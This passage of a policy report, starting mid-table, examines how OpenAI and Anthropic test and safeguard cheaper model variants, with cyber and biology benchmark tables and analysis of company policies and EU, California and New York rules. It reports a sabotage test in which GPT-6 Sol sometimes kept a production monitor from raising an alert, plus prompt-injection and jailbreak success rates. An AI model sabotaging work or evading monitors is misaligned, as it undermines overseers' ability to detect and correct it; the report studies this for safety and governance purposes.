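| Exploiting recently disclosed flaws | – | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Finding flaws in JavaScript engines | 79.1% | 85.4% | 66.3% | 34.2% |
| Developing working exploits (ExploitGym) | 30.3% | – | 22.1% | 11.6% |
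| Breaking isolation software (22 targets) | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

On these tests, GPT-6 Sol is much closer to its predecessor than to Astra. The result on recently disclosed flaws is the most informative, because the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on an older set of known flaws, but OpenAI warns that such scores may be inflated because models may have seen the answers. OpenAI's internal safety group recommended treating both models as High, and both got the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, which implies that Luna still has no activation classifiers and that neither model has Astra's new monitoring.

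GPT-6 Sol scored low partly because it writes less than GPT-5.6 Sol. When both used similar numbers of output tokens, GPT-6 Sol did about as well at finding flaws in JavaScript engines and better on ExploitGym, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached higher maximum scores by using more tokens. An attacker can partly compensate by running the new model more times, at half the price per token. But the extra attempts would have to raise its success rate on recent flaws almost sixfold to match Astra's, so the High rating looks right.

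The biology results are less orderly. A model doesn't have to pass every test to count as High. Luna exceeded OpenAI's threshold on two of the four tests for that level, with 49.1% on virology questions where the threshold is 31%, and fell well short on the other two. Treating it as High was therefore a cautious choice. For the Critical level, OpenAI tested Sol on four further tasks:

| Biology test | Critical level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
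|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which altered virus shells can still package genes | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 |
| Protein function | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.273 |
| Coronavirus entry into cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.463 |
| Evolution of bacterial viruses (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

GPT-6 Sol scored slightly higher than Astra, which costs five times as much, on two of the four tests, but the differences are small enough to be noise. On the last test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol came closest to the Critical level.

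OpenAI did not run these four tests on Luna, considering them unnecessary because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High level. This reasoning draws on a stronger model's results, but it also assumes that the ranking on one set of skills holds for another, and the table shows that rankings can change with the skill. Luna is still probably below the Critical level, since on three of the tests it would have to do far better than any model in the table to reach it. The margin is smaller on the first test, where all three models scored around 0.53 and the Critical level is 0.60. Software can calculate all four scores, so testing Luna would probably have cost little compared with a trial involving people.

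OpenAI published less about whether the safeguards work on the models it was about to ship. For GPT-6 Sol and Luna, it reported how often the models refuse, but not how much the filters catch or how well the complete system withstands expert attackers. An unpublished internal report may contain those results. OpenAI did include Sol in one monitoring test, in which it had the model attempt sabotage. Sol sometimes kept OpenAI's production monitoring system from assigning the priority that alerts the security team, but a more sensitive monitor that could read both Sol's reasoning and its actions caught almost every attempt.

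OpenAI already has a simple way to check whether safeguards carry over. A week after releasing GPT-6 Sol, it launched dots, agents that run Astra continuously in the background. It sent the same cybersecurity requests through dots and its coding tool Codex. The safeguards blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and attack exercises in both products. They blocked 87.5% of the highest-risk requests in dots and 85% in Codex. Running the same test on Astra, Sol and Luna would show whether the cheaper models are equally well protected.

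### GPT-6.2 Sol

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol at the same price as GPT-6 Sol, but its cybersecurity rating is Critical, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the two GPT-6.2 models are also both rated High in biology and chemistry, and differ only in self-improvement, where Sol is below High.

The model sold as Sol, at that price, moved from High to Critical in eight weeks. A developer that assigned safeguards by rank or price would have kept the old ones. OpenAI instead applied what it calls its strongest safeguards yet to both models, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI also found that both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and it adjusted what they refuse in high-risk areas. Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards on his blog, thought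 this only partly made up for the lost resistance.

Strong safeguards take a larger share of a cheap model's revenue. If monitoring costs $2 per million output tokens, that is 5% of GPT-6.2 Astra's $40 price and 20% of GPT-6.2 Sol's $10 price. The next cheap model to reach the Critical level could be one like Luna, whose output costs $0.50. The same monitoring would then cost four times what the customer pays, so a developer would have to raise the price, make the monitor much cheaper or apply it to fewer conversations.

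### How Anthropic classifies Sonnet and Haiku

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 covers new weapons, which take rare expertise. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the question for CB-2 is whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work.

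Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5.5 doesn't reach the higher thresholds because Opus 5.5, which is stronger on most tests, doesn't reach them either. For research autonomy, it cited its capability index, on which Sonnet scored just below Opus. Even a small gap is enough to support this conclusion, as long as Opus is clearly below the threshold and Sonnet has no unusual strengths.

However, the inference doesn't determine which filters Sonnet 5.5 needs. Opus 5.5 is also below CB-2, yet Anthropic gives it broader filters that also restrict biology research with both good and harmful uses. Sonnet 5.5 got the narrower filters of the older Opus 5. Anthropic justified this by separately estimating that Sonnet's ability to help develop new weapons is similar to Opus 5's or lower, and well below Opus 5.5's.

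Sonnet's difficulty with long, open-ended research tasks supports that estimate. But it scored close to Opus 5.5 on three automated tests for the lower threshold. These findings are compatible because helping a beginner make a known weapon takes different skills from inventing a new one. The choice of filters therefore depends on how far below CB-2 a model falls, and Anthropic's summary gives no score at which the broader filters begin to apply.

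Haiku 5.5 also got Opus 5's filters. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, although the company skipped the tests with human experts and participants. Skipping them did little harm for that threshold, because they could have shown that Haiku was less dangerous than Anthropic assumed, but the model already has the filters CB-1 calls for. The same applies to OpenAI's High rating for Luna. Developers can skip some tests if they assume a model has crossed a threshold, but they need evidence to assume it hasn't.

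### The RNA exception

At CB-2, Anthropic made the less cautious assumption, even though Haiku had beaten Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences.

The exception matters more because Anthropic has so few automated tests at this level. Its system card for Opus 5 lists only two, the RNA task and a virus-shell test that shares its name with one of OpenAI's. The Sonnet 5 card lists the same two. According to MCNAIR, Anthropic introduced the RNA task with Opus 4.8 in May 2026, and no newer automated test for CB-2 had appeared by the time of its review. If Haiku took a similar set of tests, it beat stronger models on part of one test out of only a few, which is harder to dismiss than one exception among fifty tests.

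Haiku's weakness at designing new sequences is only partly reassuring, because someone with a good predictor can use ordinary software to propose candidates and keep those with the best predictions. Anthropic's conclusion is still probably right, because an advantage at one narrow task is much less than the ability to replace a team of experts, and specialised biology software already makes predictions of this kind.

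MCNAIR reports that Anthropic ran several evaluations of Mythos 5.1 with people, as well as automated ones. Anthropic could have made its assessment of Haiku firmer by giving a few experts access to the model for RNA work alone, without repeating the whole programme. An unexpectedly high score is a good reason to look more closely at the skill being tested, even in a model that isn't at the frontier.

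### Haiku's safety standard in 2025

A year earlier, in October 2025, Anthropic released its cheapest model, Haiku 4.5, under AI Safety Level 2, while its middle model, Sonnet 4.5, was already under the stricter Level 3. Level 3 added better security against theft of the model's weights and filters to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* lists automated biology tests for both Level 3 and Level 4, so Anthropic did not base Haiku's lower level on its small size alone.

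Selling models with different levels of safeguards at the same time is a problem only if the tests are wrong. If Haiku 4.5 couldn't help much with a weapon, someone blocked by Sonnet's filters gained little by switching to it. But if the tests were wrong and it could, Sonnet's filters protected against very little, because the same company sold the unfiltered model for less.

With Haiku 5.5, the difference between the two lines disappeared. Anthropic found that this model, its cheapest, roughly matched or beat Sonnet 5, the previous middle model, on four automated tests related to CB-1, so Haiku 5.5 needed the same filters. A low safety standard for a cheap line of models is therefore likely to be temporary, and the developer has to review it with every release.

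### Leaving a dangerous skill out

A developer can also try to make the cheaper model less dangerous to begin with. Claude Opus 5 sold for half the price of Claude Fable 5 and was about as good at many practical tasks, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*. But it was weaker at attacking computer systems, in part because Anthropic had avoided the relevant training. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost every cybersecurity test it reported.

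This has an advantage over filters, because a jailbreak can't bring out a skill that the model lacks. It also lets the developer block less. Anthropic allowed Opus 5 users to look for vulnerabilities and later extended this permission to the more capable Fable 5.1, which otherwise blocks the same risky exchanges as Fable 5. But both defenders and attackers lose the model's help. A model that keeps improving at ordinary programming will also probably regain some of the missing ability, because finding flaws in software takes much the same skills as writing it well.

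### Tailored safeguards or full testing

The best argument for tailoring safeguards to each model is that strong filters also block legitimate users. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tests AI systems with biology prompts they should refuse and others they should answer. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which has stronger safeguards, refused 82.9% and answered 95.3%.

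Suppose that a hundred out of a million biology requests are harmful. At these rates, Astra's safeguards would stop about 17 more harmful requests than Sol's and about 37,000 more harmless ones. The second figure is probably too high, because ordinary questions may trigger the safeguards less often than SecureBio's safe prompts do. If the model is capable enough to help with a weapon, stopping 17 more harmful requests may justify blocking that many harmless ones. For a much weaker model, answering those 17 requests would do less harm, but blocking the harmless ones would be just as bad for users. Cheap models also tend to handle more requests, so even a low rate of false alarms affects many people.

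Developers can also choose safeguards based on how customers use a model. When attackers had 15 attempts at prompt injection, they succeeded against Haiku 5.5 in 0.2% of coding cases, 4.0% of tool-use cases and 24.4% of cases in which it operated a computer through the screen. Anthropic's recommended uses for Haiku include browser use, so extra checks would help most there. Applying the same checks to coding would slow it down and prevent very few attacks.

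Tailoring works only if the developer has judged the model's abilities correctly. The RNA result and GPT-6 Sol's small leads over Astra show that a cheaper model can do better than a more expensive one on individual tests. A retry option or a determined attacker can also combine several models. Testing every model in full would catch more of these cases, but trials with experts and volunteers are slow. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol only eight weeks after GPT-6 Sol, so a long human trial could finish too late to be useful.

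A developer can test a cheaper model fully without repeating every test, because some tests cost far more than others. It can reasonably infer from a stronger model that the cheaper one is below a threshold, and save human trials for unexpected results. Skipping safeguard tests is harder to justify, since the flagship's results don't establish a minimum for any other model and most of these tests run automatically. If the filters catch 80.6% of dangerous cybersecurity examples on the flagship but only 75% on the cheaper model, testing about 860 examples on each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer could also run the jailbreaks it already has from attacking the flagship against every model it sells.

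## What company policies and laws require before a cheaper model ships

Developers decide for themselves how to test most cheaper models, but written rules set a minimum. The oldest are company policies. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on these policies.

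A rule's requirements for a cheaper model depend mainly on its trigger, the event that obliges the developer to test or report. The trigger can be a rise in capability, the amount of computation used in training, a change to an existing model, or a release. A developer can cut costs by serving the same model at lower precision, distilling it into a smaller one, or launching a cheaper new generation, and a rule that applies to one of these may not apply to the others.

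### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the High and Critical ratings, and OpenAI was still using it when it rated Astra Critical in September 2026. The framework covers any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless a safeguards report already addresses the risk. Its examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and any update or distilled model whose capability rises unexpectedly. In doubtful cases, a group of OpenAI leaders decides whether the policy applies.

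According to a footnote, versions that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from a model below the High level ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that they are significantly more capable. This treats the original model's test results as an upper limit on the copy's capabilities, which is reasonable as long as the results are up to date. But OpenAI treats any single round of capability tests as a lower bound, because people may later find ways to get more out of a model. A copy made a year later could therefore inherit a rating that is too low.

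The footnote doesn't cover copies of OpenAI's recent flagships, which are already High or Critical. Under its policy, OpenAI has to decide whether the existing safeguards report still applies to these copies, and it expects most releases to need little new stress-testing. Suppose OpenAI distilled a High model and put the same filters around the copy. If the copy had lost a third of its refusals but gained no new skills, a rule based on rising capability would not flag the loss. The policy also calls for a review when a significant change in deployment conditions makes an earlier report inapplicable. A large loss of refusals might count as such a change, but OpenAI would have to measure the copy's refusals to detect it.

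In August 2026, OpenAI added a monitoring requirement for its internal work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The requirement depends on capability rather than price, so it would also cover a future Luna that matched Sol.

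### The dispute over GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, one day before the date on the Preparedness Framework. The model cost less than GPT-4o, was better at programming, and came with two even cheaper variants. OpenAI published no system card for it, which a spokesperson told TechCrunch was because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, called system cards the industry's main tool for transparency.

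The following week, the security firm SplxAI reported that in about 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o. In May, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and published safety scores for it on a new web page. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, argued that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and was no more intelligent than o3. His argument is a good one about dangerous abilities, but it doesn't answer SplxAI's finding, because a model can be less intelligent than o3 and still be easier to misuse.

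OpenAI's recent system cards cover even its cheapest models. California has passed a law that defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it, so a company can no longer avoid reporting there just by saying a model isn't a frontier model.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all the models it offers to the public. It may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. A new model needs a separate analysis only when it is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public. A cheaper variant released alongside a stronger flagship would almost never meet that condition.

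A cheap model could therefore be on sale for about seven months before a Risk Report covers it. Each report describes the models available on a chosen date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. A new Haiku released the day after that date would miss the report, and the next report might not come out until six months after that one. In practice, Anthropic's system cards fill much of this gap.

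The policy does apply to some changes in how a model is served. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with the protections described in a Risk Report, or to disclose noteworthy departures, usually in the next report. This would cover a change that weakened a filter, though the public might not learn of it until months later.

Both companies' earlier policies tied testing to increases in effective compute, which is the amount of training computation adjusted for better training methods. A model trained with half the computation, by a method ten times as efficient, has five times the effective compute. From October 2024, Anthropic reassessed its models after a fourfold increase or six months of improvements after training. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning progress. A cheap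 new generation of models could therefore reach these compute thresholds, but a quantized copy could not.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework instead requires a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another assessment only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Because this requirement, like OpenAI's, depends on improvement, a version that became less safe without becoming more capable would not need a new assessment.

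### The EU exemption for similarly safe models

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025 and gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026.

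The Code's safety chapter, online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, normally requires a full risk assessment with independent outside evaluators before release. It reduces these duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer releasing an Opus, a Sonnet and a Haiku together, who would demonstrate that Opus is safe and apply similar protections to Sonnet.

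The reference model must have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The developer must also know it well enough to make the comparison, which the Code assumes for a company's own models. The cheaper model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question.
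2. Its scores on light benchmarks, both of general ability and of the dangerous skill, are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to suspect an increase.

The exemption applies to one risk at a time, so a model might qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. A developer that uses the exemption can skip the outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-month report updates otherwise required for its most capable models. It still has to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model qualifies.

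The second condition is stricter than it looks. If two equally capable models take ten independent benchmarks, the chance that the new one scores no higher on any of them is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The Code therefore allows for measurement error and for minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, but it sets no number for either allowance and tells developers to leave a wide safety margin when they are uncertain. If Opus 5 were the reference model, for example, Anthropic would have to argue that Haiku 5.5's higher RNA score was too narrow an advantage to matter.

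The third condition goes further than the company policies because it also covers behaviour and safeguards. If GPT-5.6 Sol were the reference model, for example, OpenAI would have to show that Luna's weaker abilities made up for its lack of activation classifiers. But the condition mentions only known differences, so a developer that never tested the cheaper model's refusals could say it knew of no loss. The Code's instruction to allow for uncertainty makes that claim harder to defend.

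The exemption can end in two ways. If the developer deliberately changes the model enough to undermine its safety case, it must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. If the reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence shows its risks are unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped. By then, the developer may have replaced the cheap model without fully assessing it.

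The Code limits gradual decline from one model to the next. A model that relied on the exemption has not completed the full assessment, so it apparently can't be the reference for a later model. Each successor then has to match the same fully assessed model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, adopts the exemption from six-monthly updates. It says OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests, such as when it releases an updated model. The Code is firmer, because its signatories promise to run such tests at chosen trigger points throughout a model's life.

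### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law requires these large developers to publish and follow a safety framework but doesn't prescribe the tests, so a developer with an undemanding framework can comply with few tests.

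The law doesn't define "substantially modified" either. It requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a model qualifies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its framework under SB 53 but gives no specific test. Its closest passage, which concerns the EU, mentions further training that materially changes a model's capabilities. By that standard, a quantized copy would probably not need a new report.

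For a distilled model, the answer can depend on how the developer made it. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a student with 50 billion weights that learns from 15 trillion tokens needs

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

If the student starts from random weights and only its own training counts, it is below both the Californian and the EU thresholds. If the developer instead prunes a flagship model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, then trains the pruned model by distillation, the flagship's training also counts under SB 53. That makes the second student a frontier model, even though it could have the same size, price and abilities as the first.

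New York's legislature tried to close this gap. The RAISE Act, as it passed in June 2025, expressly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Before signing, she agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the June definition may no longer apply. Under wording like California's, a student model trained from random weights would be covered only if its own training used enough computation to pass the threshold.

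The same cost cut can therefore lead to very different duties:

| Rule | Same model at lower precision | Distilled smaller model | Cheaper new generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | Review if earlier reports no longer apply | Tests if capability rises unexpectedly | Tests if OpenAI considers it a frontier model |
| Anthropic's policy | Noteworthy changes to protections go in the next Risk Report | Next Risk Report | Next Risk Report, or at release if significantly more capable |
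| Google DeepMind's policy | Assessment if materially better | Assessment if it counts as a new frontier model | Assessment at first release |
| EU Code | New assessment if the change undermines the safety case | Reduced duties if similarly safe | Reduced duties if similarly safe |
| SB 53 | Report if "substantially modified" | Depends on training computation | Report if above 10²⁶ operations |

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

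The US government has also intervened in a release without a published trigger for doing so. On 26 June 2026, at the government's request, OpenAI gave only a small group of trusted partners access to GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the preview covered Terra and Luna as well as the flagship, Sol. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and it gave them the partners' names.

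Including the cheaper variants was consistent with OpenAI's High ratings for all three models. But nobody published the government's reasons, so it's unclear whether officials were worried about Luna itself or treated the three models as one release. OpenAI objected to making such previews the norm, because they keep the best tools from users and cyber defenders. It accepted this one as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

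### Arguments for and against lighter duties

Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which is about three weeks longer than GPT-6 Sol's time as OpenAI's current version. If every update needed a full assessment, developers would have to release fewer updates or keep older models on sale for longer. That could make users less safe, since GPT-6 Sol did better than its predecessor on most of OpenAI's safety tests.

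Qualified evaluators are also so scarce that the Code excuses developers who look for one and can't find one. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could exceed the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. If evaluators had to examine every cheap variant, they would have less time for the models most likely to have new dangerous abilities. Anthropic similarly suggests that a single analysis could cover a broad category of models.

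The main argument against lighter duties is that a low price increases use. The Code lists the number of users and the ease of running a model at scale among the sources of risk, but the exemption's benchmarks measure only what the model can do. If a cheap model handles 20 times as many requests as the flagship and its safeguards fail half as often per request, it still produces 10 times as many failures.

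The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it judges whether its own model qualifies for the exemption, and a model that qualifies doesn't need the outside evaluators who might have disagreed. The AI Office receives the developer's justification but may not see the problem if the developer ran the wrong tests. A short outside check of refusals and filters would address this and cost much less than a full assessment.

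### Changes in serving that the rules miss

A developer can reduce a model's precision, compress its cache or run fewer of its experts without announcing a release. These changes add no training computation and rarely make a model more capable, so most of the triggers don't apply. The EU Code comes closest to covering them, because it requires a new assessment when a model's behaviour changes materially and the change undermines its safety case. But the developer has to notice the change first. The Code gives an increase in computing power at the time of use as an example, whereas a developer trying to save money would reduce it, for instance by lowering the default reasoning effort.

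Routing is even harder to fit into these rules. If a developer sends more requests to its cheapest model, many users get different answers and different safeguards, although no individual model has changed. The Code requires a prior assessment only for deliberate changes, so accidental faults like those at Anthropic in 2025 also go unchecked before release. Its rules on serious incidents apply once a model has contributed to harm such as a death or a major security breach, so a small fall in refusals may never trigger them.

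Other companies can make similar changes to open-weight models. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Quantization uses far less than that, so a company that quantizes a model generally doesn't take on those duties, even if quantization removes many of the model's refusals.

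These rules mostly do not cover ordinary reliability. SB 53 covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harm on a still larger scale. If a cheaper coding agent deletes its users' files twice as often as the old one, its developer has probably not broken any of these rules. Customers who need protection from such failures have to write it into their contracts, for example by requiring notice before the developer changes a model's precision or default settings.
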